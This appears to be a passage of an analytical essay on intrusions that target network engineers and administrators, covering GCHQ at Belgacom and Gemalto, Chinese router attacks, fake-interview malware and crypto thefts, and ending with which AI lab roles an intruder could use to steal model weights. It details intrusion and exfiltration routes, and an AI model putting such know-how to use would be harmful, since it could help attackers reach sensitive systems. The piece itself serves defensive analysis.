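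Steffen told Deutsche Welle that the only explanation he could think of was an internet link the company had provided to the Syrian opposition. An archive record for GCHQ's *NAC BUDE Partnership* (2014) dates the paper to 2008, three years before the Syrian war began, although Der Spiegel's reporters called it undated. If the 2008 date is correct, his explanation must be wrong, and GCHQ was listing engineers as targets before its analysts started trying to find NOCs automatically.

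Steffen had another idea that fits the timing better. He told The Intercept that a spy agency might have considered Stellar's customers' traffic hard to reach because they didn't send it over ordinary fibre-optic lines. After the Belgacom reports, he asked his staff to avoid LinkedIn because he believed the case had involved fake profiles.

### OPEC

Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ also used QUANTUM INSERT against the Vienna headquarters of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. The Independent, relaying the magazine's reporting, said the British and American agencies bugged nine employees' computers. IT Pro adds that the British gained administrator privileges on OPEC's network and reached two servers with "many documents of interest".

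These accounts don't mention what jobs the nine people did. GCHQ wanted OPEC's own documents, so it may have targeted some of the nine for their work. The OPEC case is therefore weaker evidence than Belgacom that GCHQ chose people for their technical access. It does show that GCHQ wanted administrator privileges, though it may not have started with an administrator's computer.

### What encryption did to the attack

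QUANTUM INSERT worked on LinkedIn because part of a visit to the site still crossed the internet unencrypted. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, hides the cookie that would identify the engineer. It also lets the browser check every reply with keys agreed with the real site, so the browser rejects a forged reply even if it arrives first.

Offering HTTPS doesn't fully protect the start of a visit to a site. If somebody types the site's name without "https", the browser may send an unencrypted request and wait for the site to redirect it to the encrypted version. An attacker can answer that request instead. A site can prevent this on later visits with a setting called HSTS, which makes the browser use only HTTPS with that site. HSTS protects the first visit only if the browser's maker has included the site in a built-in list.

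Fox-IT concluded in 2015 that HTTPS combined with HSTS "can reduce the effectiveness" of QUANTUM INSERT. It also said that sites could make the race harder for an attacker to win by storing copies of their pages on servers close to users. In a talk on the same research, Fox-IT advised sites to encrypt everything on a page, because an attacker could otherwise forge the reply to a request for a single image or script.

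Fox-IT had good reason to be cautious in its wording in 2015, when many sites still didn't use encryption consistently. Now that most do, an agency would struggle to repeat the LinkedIn attack as GCHQ carried it out. The spread of encryption probably hurt GCHQ more than the NSA, if GCHQ really relied on a version of the technique for 80% of its break-ins.

An attacker who knows the engineers' address range can still inject malware by waiting for an unencrypted request from it, perhaps to an old website or from a program that downloads updates insecurely. The attacker doesn't need a cookie, since the NSA's slides list fixed internet addresses among the selectors with which QUANTUM had the greatest success. Targeting an address is less precise than following one person's LinkedIn cookie, and could easily infect the wrong employee if several share a gateway.

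Encryption also depends on the computer trusting the right certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Some companies install an extra root certificate on employees' computers so they can inspect encrypted traffic. Cloudflare's *Monsters in the Middleboxes* warns that anyone who controls a trusted root certificate could impersonate websites, forge replies and read the traffic. An attacker would still need to steal the company's secret key or install their own certificate on the machine, which is harder than reading a cookie. But a company that inspects its engineers' traffic this way has one more key to protect.

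The same attack can be even easier on a company's internal network, where tools often lack the encryption that public websites now have. Fox-IT pointed out that an intruder who is already inside can use it to move from one computer to another. This could get them from a salesperson's laptop to an administrator's.

### Why engineers are still worth targeting

Encryption made one way of reaching engineers much harder, but an engineer's computer still contains what an intruder wants. GCHQ's *CNE access to core mobile networks* lists kinds of machines inside phone companies and the reasons for entering them, none of which depends on how the implant arrives. The list includes "network engineers machines for network maps", sales staff's machines for customer information, and billing servers, which GCHQ could use to keep text messages off a customer's bill.

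Even at Belgacom, GCHQ seems to have had other ways in, judging by the two computers in the DMZ. An attacker today can send an engineer a convincing message, try a password from a stolen database or exploit a flaw in the equipment that connects remote staff to the office. The target is more likely to notice a strange message or a failed login than a QUANTUM INSERT attack, but these methods don't require access to a cable, so many more attackers can use them.

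Encryption can also make engineers more valuable targets, because when an agency can read less of what crosses a cable, it has more reason to go after the people who run the machines at either end. The Intercept reported that GCHQ began developing its methods for hacking telecommunications networks partly because of what it called the "encryption problem".

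## Reading engineers' mail to steal SIM card keys

GCHQ wanted the Belgacom engineers' computers because they gave access to the routers. In early 2010, another GCHQ team wanted the secret keys of SIM cards. Staff at phone companies and their suppliers were already emailing these keys to each other, so the team could often get them without breaking into anything.

### What a SIM key does

Every SIM card contains a secret number, the Ki, and the phone company keeps a copy. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The card uses this number and the Ki to calculate a reply, which proves that the customer is genuine, and a temporary key, which encrypts the call between the phone and the mast. The network does the same calculation with its copy of the Ki.

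The random number travels unencrypted. As Electrospaces pointed out in *NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* (2015), anyone who records the radio signal and has the Ki can therefore work out the temporary key and decrypt the call. The Ki doesn't change from call to call, so a thief can also use it on recordings made before the theft, and the phone company sees no sign of the recording or the decryption.

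But the Ki protects only the radio link. Calls cross the phone company's cables without this encryption, so a spy who taps those cables doesn't need the key. Electrospaces concluded that the keys were probably meant for military operations, in which soldiers or aircraft record phone calls from nearby. Most of the countries GCHQ was interested in, such as Afghanistan and Yemen, fit that explanation. The Intercept suggested that the agencies could also use the keys to decrypt officials' calls that antennas on embassy roofs pick up. That is possible, but nobody can predict which card in a batch of several hundred thousand an official will use.

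### Why the keys were in the mail

Phone companies generally buy SIM cards from specialist manufacturers, which write a Ki onto each card at a "personalisation centre". A phone company can't recognise the new cards until it has the same keys, so the manufacturer sends it a file that pairs each Ki with an IMSI, the number that identifies a subscriber to the network. These files can be very large. In 2011 Gemalto sent Deutsche Telekom 450,000 cards in a single shipment, according to shipping records that The Intercept obtained.

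Companies often sent the files by email or FTP, an old file transfer method. Many used simple encryption that GCHQ could break, and a few used none. The cryptographer Matthew Green told The Intercept that phone companies probably thought of the keys mainly as protection against billing fraud, which would explain the carelessness.

GCHQ also found keys in everyday correspondence. Its list of results includes messages about new activations and replacement SIM cards. Another message, labelled "Huawei", was about an inconsistency in a phone company's subscriber database and contained 83 lines of data. Apparently, someone had sent customers' keys to the equipment maker, or received them from it, while trying to fix a fault.

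### The 2010 trial

GCHQ's analysts were already searching intercepted messages by hand for the terms "Ki" and "IMSI" close together. A search might return several thousand results, of which a few hundred were useful. *PCS Harvesting at Scale* describes a trial in which a program ran the search, picked out the lines that looked like keys, and collected every email address in the messages containing those lines.

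The program searched only traffic that GCHQ had collected by targeting particular identifiers, so some of these employees were already under surveillance. In an example query in the appendix, the analyst's justification is roughly that the search is for research into SIM card supply, with no mention of a suspect.

The trial covered about three months, in six slightly overlapping periods. The last column below divides the keys by the addresses.

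| Two weeks from | Email addresses | Items containing keys | Keys | Keys per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 | 130 | 18 | 7,802 | 60 |
| 13 January 2010 | 4 | 39 | 8,960 | 2,240 |
| 27 January | 18 | 42 | 1,809 | 101 |
| 10 February | 4 | 50 | 2,348 | 587 |
| 24 February | 6 | 3 | 84,937 | 14,156 |
| 10 March | 9 | 8 | 473 | 53 |

The total is about 106,000 keys, though some may still have been encrypted and others were paired with network codes that don't exist. The Intercept wrote that GCHQ harvested millions of keys in this period. That figure presumably includes keys from other sources, because GCHQ received many of its larger batches from partners and could sometimes generate a large batch from a few keys it already had.

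In a two-week comparison on one Afghan network, analysts found 14 items by hand and the program found 12 across all networks. Only three items were in both sets. The program missed messages that didn't contain the word "IMSI".

GCHQ also used the results to find new people to target. It gave each of 154 email addresses a score and listed several high scorers as candidates for further research. The highest belonged to someone at Huawei whom GCHQ had not targeted before. Others included a Gmail address and a webmail account that seemed to belong to an Ericsson employee.

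The GCHQ report scored addresses by how often they appeared alongside key data, and only suggested looking more closely at high scorers. The Intercept described this slightly differently, reporting that the scores measured how often people mentioned certain technical terms and that GCHQ then searched the top scorers' accounts more intensively. The score was a poor guide to who handled the most keys, because a huge list in one unbroken block counted only once. The report acknowledged this problem and favoured counting the IMSIs instead.

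The analysts had concentrated on SIM suppliers and phone companies, so the types of organisation in the results surprised them. Email addresses at hardware companies such as Huawei and Ericsson appeared with keys 743 times, compared with 603 times for phone companies, 298 for general webmail and only 38 for SIM suppliers. GCHQ thought the suppliers might have started using strong encryption while everyone else had not.

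### What the yield per person means

According to The Intercept, GCHQ "accessed the emails of 130 people" in one period and got nearly 8,000 keys, then got 85,000 in another by mining six email addresses. That is about 62 keys per person in the first period and about 14,000 per address in the second. A few employees may have had access to far more keys than their colleagues, and GCHQ may have learned to identify them.

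The figures don't support either conclusion. The 130 and the six are the numbers of addresses the program found in messages containing keys, not the numbers of mailboxes it searched. The addresses could belong to senders, recipients, people copied in or shared mailboxes.

The second period's yield also depends almost entirely on one batch. Of the period's 84,937 keys, 84,874 belonged to a single Somali phone company. Without them, the six addresses would have yielded 63 keys, about ten each, which is fewer than in the first period. GCHQ wasn't looking for Somali keys, but it passed them to the NSA. According to The Intercept, GCHQ had collected 300,000 by June.

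The trial does show how much one message can expose. If someone forwards a file of 85,000 keys, their mailbox is as valuable to a spy as an administrator's password for as long as the file stays there, even if they have no special rights on any network.

It also suggests that people shared keys widely. The 130 addresses came from only 18 items, an average of at least seven per item. Each extra recipient gave GCHQ another account where it might find the same keys.

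### From mailboxes to Gemalto's network

GCHQ's programme against Gemalto was code-named DAPINO GAMMA. In April 2010, the month of the trial report, GCHQ and the NSA set up a joint Mobile Handset Exploitation Team, whose main tasks included breaking into SIM manufacturers. The published papers don't explain why GCHQ went beyond reading mail, but the big suppliers' growing use of encryption would have been a good reason.

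On a slide that The Intercept dates to 2010, GCHQ claimed to have Gemalto's "entire network" and to have "successfully implanted several machines". GCHQ's papers from 2011 make the first claim look exaggerated, because the agency still seems to have been looking for a way into the network's most important parts. *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence and IPT keys*, a list of aims for a workshop, includes getting into the French headquarters to reach "core data repositories" and finding addresses that might lead into a personalisation centre, for example in Poland. A separate GCHQ list from January 2011 includes target centres in 20 countries, all outside the Five Eyes.

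The workshop page also mentions an existing warrant for DAPINO GAMMA, so someone had apparently authorised the work. The warrant itself is not public.

The analysts wanted more of the internet addresses that Gemalto's employees used, in case the hackers needed another way in. In 2011 GCHQ launched an operation called HIGHLAND FLING to go through the email accounts of Gemalto employees in France and Poland. The Intercept reported that GCHQ obtained usernames and passwords for its Gemalto targets' Facebook accounts, but did not say what GCHQ did with them. A password is more useful than the cookies GCHQ used to recognise people in traffic, because a spy can use it to read private messages, write to colleagues as the account's owner, and try to log in to the company's systems.

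GCHQ's *DAPINO GAMMA Gemalto Yuaawaa Wiki* shows most clearly how analysts chose among employees. The analysts had found an email that a file-sharing service sold by Gemalto had sent to several of the company's staff, and they looked up the recipients one by one. A marketing manager in France seemed to be "some sort of administrator" for the service, but the analysts had seen no sign that this person would have useful data and recommended no follow-up. They also saw no need to investigate an account manager in Dubai, because they already had good coverage of that office.

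The person who interested them was apparently a sales manager in Thailand. They had seen him send "output files" encrypted with PGP, a common encryption program, and noted that he would be a good place to start if GCHQ became more interested in the area. In the SIM business, output files are the data a manufacturer sends back to the phone company, so these files probably contained keys.

PGP may well have kept GCHQ from reading the files, but it didn't hide who sent them. The next step would have been to break into the sender's computer, which might have held the unencrypted originals. There is no evidence that GCHQ did so. But its analysts had picked a salesman over a possible administrator, which makes sense if they were choosing people by the data they handled rather than by their technical rights.

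### Gemalto's investigation and its critics

Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story broke. It accepted that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" and described two sophisticated attacks from 2010 that might have been part of it. In June, someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, someone sent a phone company emails that appeared to come from Gemalto, with an attachment that could download malware. Around the same time, Gemalto detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt regularly with customers.

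The company argued that none of this could have led to a massive theft of keys. It said it kept the keys on separate networks, where it had found no breach, and that by 2010 it normally sent them to customers through a secure system. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one.

The last point is strong because it means the largest batch in the trial didn't come from Gemalto. Electrospaces also found nothing in the documents linking the harvested keys specifically to Gemalto, and called headlines about access to billions of phones wildly exaggerated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by The Register (2015), had made a similarly sweeping claim, comparing the security of mobile calls to that of FM radio.

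Gemalto also wrote that only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys, about 2%, came from SIM suppliers. But the 1,719 can't be exchanges, because the program found just 160 items in the whole trial. The figures count how often addresses of each type appeared alongside keys, and an address could belong to a recipient.

Critics mainly objected to the speed of the investigation. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Fox-IT co-founder Ronald Prins said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in that time. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Gemalto seemed only to have asked its security team which attacks it had detected. That would not reveal a successful intrusion that nobody had noticed.

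They also disputed Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would endanger only old 2G phones. Gemalto reasoned that someone with a 3G or 4G key still couldn't connect to the network and so couldn't spy on calls. Green called this flatly incorrect, and he seems to be right about the standard system, because an eavesdropper who has recorded a call doesn't need to connect to the network. Gemalto also pointed out that some phone companies used their own secret algorithms. These would have made eavesdropping harder, but Green doubted they would stop GCHQ and the NSA.

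The evidence fits a break-in to Gemalto's office network better than it fits the theft of its central stores of keys. But a break-in to the office network was more serious than Gemalto suggested. If a sales manager was sending output files to customers, ordinary office staff were handling data that the company said it kept elsewhere.

Gemalto did not sue. Its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said that the company's conclusions would be difficult to prove legally and that going after a state was costly and slow. Some customers took the matter more seriously, and Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on the cards it had bought from Gemalto.

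### The Pakistani networks

The trial largely failed against two Pakistani phone companies, Mobilink and Telenor, although Pakistan's networks were a priority. The appendix lists ten keys for PMCL, the company that ran Mobilink. GCHQ suggested that the companies might have started sending keys more securely, or that it might have been targeting the wrong people.

Gemalto treated the first explanation as established, though it wasn't. But the company also confirmed that it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani phone companies at the time. It had an interest in saying so, and it could speak only for its own deliveries. Still, its statement, GCHQ's guess and the low number of keys from SIM suppliers together make it likely that encrypting the files defeated the search.

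It did not keep all the keys safe, because GCHQ already had a store of keys for both companies from other sources. A secure system for bulk deliveries also would not have protected the keys that staff pasted into emails about faults and replacement cards.

The industry has since tightened its procedures. *Security Guidelines for Exchange of UICC Credentials* (2020), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, covers this exchange between phone companies and card makers and marks methods with known weaknesses as "deprecated". Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson cite the reports of the SIM key thefts in *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method*, a 2025 internet standard, and write that manufacturing and delivery have improved since.

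Their standard is meant to limit the damage when someone steals a key anyway. The phone and the network create an extra temporary secret for each session, so a thief with the Ki can't decrypt old recordings. To read future traffic, the thief has to interfere with the connection, which takes more work and is easier to detect. The extension is optional and protects a customer only if both the phone and the network use it.

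## Other governments and criminals who go through engineers

GCHQ relied on tapped cables to find Belgacom's engineers and infect their computers, but other attackers don't need them. In recent cases, North Korean and Russian hackers contacted engineers directly and tried to persuade them to install malware. Chinese hackers broke into routers and used them to collect administrators' logins.

In 2022, an intruder attacked LastPass, which makes a password manager. According to LastPass, only four of its engineers had access to the keys that decrypted its backups. The intruder used a flaw in media software on the home computer of one of these engineers to record the engineer's master password, then copied backups of customers' password vaults. Limiting the keys to four people was sensible, but it also narrowed down whom the attacker needed to target.

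### Chinese hackers inside the routers

The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a warning that agencies from twelve other countries also signed, describes break-ins at phone and internet companies since at least 2021. Security companies call the hackers Salt Typhoon, among other names. The British and Canadian cyber security centres that signed the warning are part of GCHQ and CSEC, so the agencies behind the NOC slides were now telling phone companies how to keep these hackers out.

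The Chinese hackers wanted much the same thing that GCHQ had wanted from Belgacom. According to the warning, the stolen data can help China's intelligence services identify and track people's communications and movements around the world.

But the hackers first got in through publicly known flaws in internet-connected equipment, including a Cisco flaw from 2018, rather than through a person. The agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown flaw. The hackers also broke into devices at companies that didn't interest them, because they could use one company's router to reach another's.

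Once the hackers controlled a router, they went after the logins of the people who managed it. They used the router's recording function to copy its TACACS+ traffic, which carries administrators' logins to a central server for checking. TACACS+ encrypts the traffic with a shared key, but in at least one case the router's configuration stored that key in an easily reversible form. The hackers also changed some routers' settings to send login requests to a server they controlled. An administrator could therefore give away a password by logging in as usual, even with no malware on their laptop.

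The NSA specialist wanted to work in the opposite order, using the administrator's computer to get past the router's access list. The Chinese hackers were already on the router, so they could add their own addresses to the list and copy the configuration without a tool like DISCOROUTE.

They looked for much the same things the specialist hoped to find on an administrator's hard drive, including network diagrams, passwords, customer records, and lists of equipment and suppliers. They also recorded the traffic of particular customers.

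According to the warning, the hackers often break into mail servers or administrators' devices and accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. The NSA posts don't mention this reason for hacking administrators.

Installing the available updates would have closed the known ways in. To protect the logins, the agencies recommend a separate management network that customers' traffic can't reach, and that administrators use cryptographic keys instead of passwords. They also recommend an alert whenever a router starts recording traffic. In the warning's one case study, the hackers had set up a recording of TACACS+ traffic, but someone stopped them before they could go further.

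### Russian recruiters looking for administrators

A Russian campaign most closely resembles the specialist's idea of hunting administrators. On 8 August 2026, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported on the campaign, which was run by part of Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. CERT-EU, which does similar work for the EU's institutions, says the hackers had posed as recruiters and IT companies since at least May and approached system administrators and other IT staff.

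They found these people by studying job-search profiles, according to *Sandworm-Linked SopraVPN Turns Fake Interviews Into Endpoint Compromise* (Hart, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. An administrator looking for work typically lists their current employer and the systems they know. Searching such profiles is far simpler than building the NSA specialist's master list.

During a fake technical interview, the hackers gave the candidate an exercise that involved WireGuard, a widely used free VPN program. When the candidate had trouble connecting, they recommended a different program, SopraVPN. The Record reported that the hackers had built SopraVPN from WireGuard's published code and altered it to run commands hidden in the VPN's configuration files. Some of these commands were encrypted, so a quick look at the files might not have revealed them.

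The approach suits administrators especially well because setting up a VPN is an ordinary test of their skill. A sales manager might be suspicious of a recruiter who asked for the same thing.

There is much less evidence about the results. CERT-UA did not disclose how many people the hackers had approached or what they ultimately wanted. It is also unclear where the targets were, since CERT-EU describes them as worldwide while other accounts concentrate on Ukraine. The case shows that a military intelligence service chose administrators as targets and had a plausible way to reach them, but not that it got into any company's network as a result.

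CERT-UA advised companies to allow access to their systems only from devices they manage and monitor, according to ThreatCluster's *Sandworm Hackers Use Fake Job Interviews to Deploy Trojanized VPN Client* (2026). People usually look for a new job on their own computer, and infecting that computer is much less useful to an attacker if it can't connect to the employer's systems.

### The developer at Bybit's supplier

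North Korean hackers have also targeted engineers to steal money. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft to date. Several Bybit employees had to approve each large transfer, using software from another company, Safe{Wallet}. The hackers gained access through one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers.

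This developer was one of the few employees with elevated access, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security company Elastic, dates the infection to 4 February, when the developer ran a malicious program on a Mac. It is uncertain how the program got there, but Elastic infers from the file's location and the hackers' past habits that somebody persuaded the developer to download it, probably over Telegram or Discord.

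The next day the hackers were in Safe{Wallet}'s account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. Safe{Wallet} said they had bypassed the account's two-factor login by hijacking the developer's tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). AWS gives a user's computer a temporary token at login so that the user doesn't have to prove who they are again for every action. The hackers also tried to register their own device for the second factor, which would have given them more lasting access, but failed.

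They then altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers. On 21 February, the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, but it sent the money to the hackers.

The thieves went through a developer to reach Bybit, as GCHQ went through Belgacom's engineers to reach its targets. Bybit could not have prevented the theft by protecting its own engineers, because the developer worked for a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Safe{Wallet} might have stopped it by requiring a second employee to approve changes to the live page. Bybit might also have caught it by checking the transfer details on a device that didn't rely on that page.

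### An infrastructure engineer and a coding test

A second theft is better documented because the victim, LayerZero Labs, published a detailed account. Its *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how hackers stole about $292 million in cryptocurrency in April 2026. LayerZero runs a service that confirms to one blockchain what has happened on another. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, relied on this service to release funds.

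The hackers chose a developer on the team that ran the servers that supplied the service's information. On 6 March they got the developer to copy a project from GitHub, and within eight minutes malware was on the developer's Mac. The laptop's security software did not detect it.

LayerZero Labs doesn't say what the hackers told the developer, but the project was called "gtn-candidate-repo", which sounds like a test for a job applicant. The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach With FLATROOF and ROOFDECK* (2026) lists it among several fake interview exercises that the security company SentinelOne found. The exercises imitated infrastructure projects at the company the hackers claimed to be hiring for. When a candidate ran Terraform, a common tool for setting up servers, a file in the exercise caused it to download the hackers' software.

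From 30 March the hackers used the developer's stolen login sessions to explore the company's cloud systems. LayerZero Labs required two-factor login everywhere, but the stolen sessions had already passed that check, as at Safe{Wallet}. The report doesn't say whether the sessions stolen on 6 March stayed valid for more than three weeks or whether the malware kept collecting new ones.

The hackers then altered two groups of servers to give false information to the confirmation service and correct information to the company's monitoring tools. On 18 April they flooded outside servers with traffic, so the service could use only the altered ones. The service then confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the funds were gone about an hour later.

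LayerZero Labs emphasises that KelpDAO had changed its settings to accept one confirmation instead of two. That is true, and a second, independent service would probably have rejected the false transfer, but emphasising it puts much of the responsibility on the customer. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reported that the company conceded it should not have let its service act as the only check on high-value transactions.

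The company's own changes suggest that developers also had too much access and that its session controls were too weak. Developers no longer have the equivalent of administrator access to these servers, and they must request extra rights for each privileged task. The company also shortened login sessions and now checks the device at every administrative request instead of only at login. The device check should stop a thief who uses a stolen session on another machine, but it may not stop one who works through the developer's own laptop.

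CrowdStrike and Mandiant, the security firms that investigated, attributed the theft to North Korea with high confidence. They had only medium confidence that the thieves were TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit theft.

SentinelOne found the same malware on the Mac of an engineer at a small Indian IT services company. The company had no ties to cryptocurrency, according to the title of the post listed in SentinelOne's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*. The hackers may have been interested in its customers, since GitHub warned in 2023 that the group also targets suppliers of cryptocurrency firms. If so, the engineer was in much the same position as Stellar's staff.

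Google attributed another attack to the same group with moderate confidence. A developer transferred a malicious file from a personal device to a work one, and the hackers then moved into the company's cloud and tampered with its databases to steal cryptocurrency, according to a news report reposted by Fixed Intel. An employer that closely monitors work laptops may still know nothing about its employees' personal devices.

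### The maintainer of Axios

Jason Saayman is the lead maintainer of Axios, a free JavaScript library unrelated to the news site. Programmers and their automated systems download it about 100 million times a week from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. His role let him put code on a great many computers, even though he did not run anyone's network.

Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, reproduced Saayman's account of how hackers reached him in March 2026. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels for sharing LinkedIn posts, and profiles that appeared to belong to the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting, apparently with several people on the call. He saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date, and installed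 what he took to be a Teams update, which gave the hackers control of his computer.

The attackers took Saayman's npm login and published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March. The first was available for just under three hours. Microsoft (2026) linked the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group. Saayman thought the approach matched one that Google Cloud had described, in which a fake Zoom page gave the victim "troubleshooting" commands to run.

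Estimates of the damage vary widely. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reported at least 135 affected computers among those the security company monitors. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target High-Profile Node.js Maintainers* reported that over 3 million users had probably installed the malicious versions. That figure seems too high because, at 100 million downloads a week, npm would deliver about 1.8 million copies in three hours, including older, harmless versions and repeated downloads by the same automated systems.

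If npm had required a second maintainer to approve each release, Saayman's login would not have been enough to publish one. Datadog Security Labs found that the first maintainer to respond had fewer rights than the hijacked account and couldn't remove its access. Users could also have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing new versions.

The hackers approached other maintainers too. One, who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland, became suspicious because the Slack invitation came from an unfamiliar domain, the software arrived as a direct download, and the senders seemed oddly persistent. But the blogger admitted that "if I'd had more time that day, I might have clicked it". Even this experienced maintainer gave luck some of the credit, so training alone is unlikely to stop such attacks.

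### The cases beside the leaked method

| Case | How the attackers found the person | How they reached the person | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ at Belgacom, 2011 | Matched engineers' internet addresses with intercepted cookies | Forged a reply to the person's visit to LinkedIn | Engineers' computers and, later, roaming traffic |
| Chinese hackers at phone companies, since 2021 | Waited for administrators to log in to hacked routers | No contact needed | Administrators' passwords, configurations and customers' traffic |
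| Sandworm, 2026 | Job-search profiles | Fake interview with a VPN exercise | Not disclosed |
| Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, 2025 | Not known | Malicious program, probably sent in a chat | Cloud access, then about $1.5 billion |
| LayerZero Labs and KelpDAO, 2026 | Not known | Coding project, probably a fake job test | Cloud access, then about $292 million |
| Axios, 2026 | Not reported, but maintainers' names are public | Fake company, Slack workspace and Teams call | The ability to publish a malicious update |

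### What still takes a tapped cable

The leaked method required interception both to match engineers' addresses to their private accounts and to carry out QUANTUM INSERT. The recent attackers replaced both steps, in most cases with a message to someone whose job was easy to look up.

A tapped cable still has advantages. Spies who tap one can see which addresses manage a company's routers, even if the engineers publish nothing about themselves. Hackers who contact an engineer instead have to hold a conversation that the engineer may break off, remember or report.

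The Chinese hackers took over a phone company's routers, which let them copy traffic without tapping a cable or getting the company's cooperation. Any capable group can exploit an unpatched router, but few apart from intelligence services have much use for the movements of millions of phone customers.

Government backing also gives hackers time, staff and protection from arrest. The people who targeted Saayman prepared a fake company and spent about two weeks on the operation. But ordinary criminals can get a similar result with much less work. In September 2025, a developer followed an email to a fake npm site and entered a one-time login code there. The thieves then added malicious code to at least 18 popular packages, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. They were after cryptocurrency, and the attack was quickly contained.

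Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, about unknown attackers who approach developers in a similar way. Wiz's *Commit to Compromise* describes a newly identified group that invited its victim to a fake video meeting, stole the victim's logins and then changed a company's internal source code.

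### How common the route is

Published cases like these are not a fair sample of intrusions, and they probably overrepresent theft relative to spying. Three of the five recent cases in the table are North Korean, and two of those came to light because a huge amount of money disappeared. At LayerZero Labs, both the laptop's security software and the server monitoring had missed the hackers. If they had only wanted to read data, they might still be there. Belgacom found GCHQ's intrusion only because a mail server malfunctioned.

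They also include too many dramatic stories, because a fake company with its own Slack workspace gets more attention than an unpatched server. *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who hit 22 organisations through the servers those organisations used to configure their Check Point firewalls. Such a server can give an intruder many of an administrator's powers without the intruder having to identify the administrator.

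Broader statistics support this, though the ones cited here predate these cases. In the 2024 investigations where Mandiant could identify how an intrusion began, the most common starting point was a software flaw, at 33%, compared with 16% for stolen credentials and 14% for phishing emails. These figures don't show how many of the stolen credentials or phished accounts belonged to administrators, so they can't be used to calculate how often attackers single out engineers. It is safe to conclude that a company with well-protected administrators but unpatched equipment is still easy to enter.

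But the figures also understate how much administrators matter, because they count only the first step of an intrusion. An investigator would record the Chinese intrusions as exploited flaws, even though the hackers went on to collect administrators' passwords and use them to reach other devices. Often the first step isn't known. The NSA and its partners call how the hackers get in "a critical information gap" and ask victims to report what they find. Some of these unexplained intrusions may have started with an engineer's stolen login.

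## What the method would find at an AI lab

GCHQ targeted the Belgacom engineers because they ran equipment that carried other people's traffic. The infrastructure staff of an AI lab similarly run the systems that carry customers' conversations. An agency following a foreign official could learn a lot from what the official asks a chatbot, and it would target the engineer who keeps the chatbot running only to get access to those conversations.

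A lab also has things a spy would want for their own sake. The most valuable are probably the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards and without paying to train it. An intruder in the training systems could sabotage a new model or change how it behaves.

### Whose access matters

Labs don't publish who has access to what, so the table sketches the access each job usually requires. The last column assumes the lab has set sensible limits on each account, which won't always be true.

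| Role | What one compromised account could reach | What it usually couldn't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator, who keeps the training computers running | Machines that hold the weights in memory | Send a large copy out, if the cluster blocks outbound traffic |
| Cloud administrator, who manages rented computers and storage | Stored weights, if the account can change its own permissions | Erase logs that go to an account someone else controls |
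| Identity engineer, who runs the login system | Most colleagues' accounts, by resetting their logins | Open systems that need approval outside the login system |
| Security engineer, who runs monitoring and laptop protection | Company laptops, and the alerts that might reveal an intruder | Read the weights directly |
| Engineer who runs training code | Copies of the model in training, its data and its settings | Open customers' conversations |
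| Deployment engineer, who puts finished models into service | The servers that answer customers, and the weights on them | Release new code without a colleague's review |
| Engineer at a cloud provider | The software underneath many customers' systems | Read data encrypted with keys that only the lab holds |
| Data centre technician | The hardware | Log in to what is running on it |
| Contractor, such as a data labeller | The models the contractor works with | Copy the weights |

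Identity engineers, who manage staff logins, are easy to overlook. A lab might let only five people copy the weights, but anyone who can reset those five people's logins can in effect copy the weights too. If one account can take over the accounts of two approvers, it can also defeat a rule that two people must approve each request.

A security engineer may have no access to the weights, but the software that protects company laptops often lets its operators install programs on them, including on the laptops of people who do have access. An intruder who took over the engineer's account could also read the security alerts, much as the Chinese hackers in phone companies used administrators' accounts to check whether anyone had noticed them.

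Model weights are far bigger than anything GCHQ took from people's mail. Even the 300,000 Somali SIM keys that GCHQ had collected by June 2010 would fit in an email attachment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes. A thief would need about 44 hours to send that over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, but less than half an hour from a data centre with 10 gigabits a second of spare bandwidth. An engineer's laptop is therefore a poor place to put the copy, though it may be a good place from which to send commands to a cluster.

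Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a security drive in early April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is held all the time, not only for an approved task. Anthropic also set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts still have standing access.

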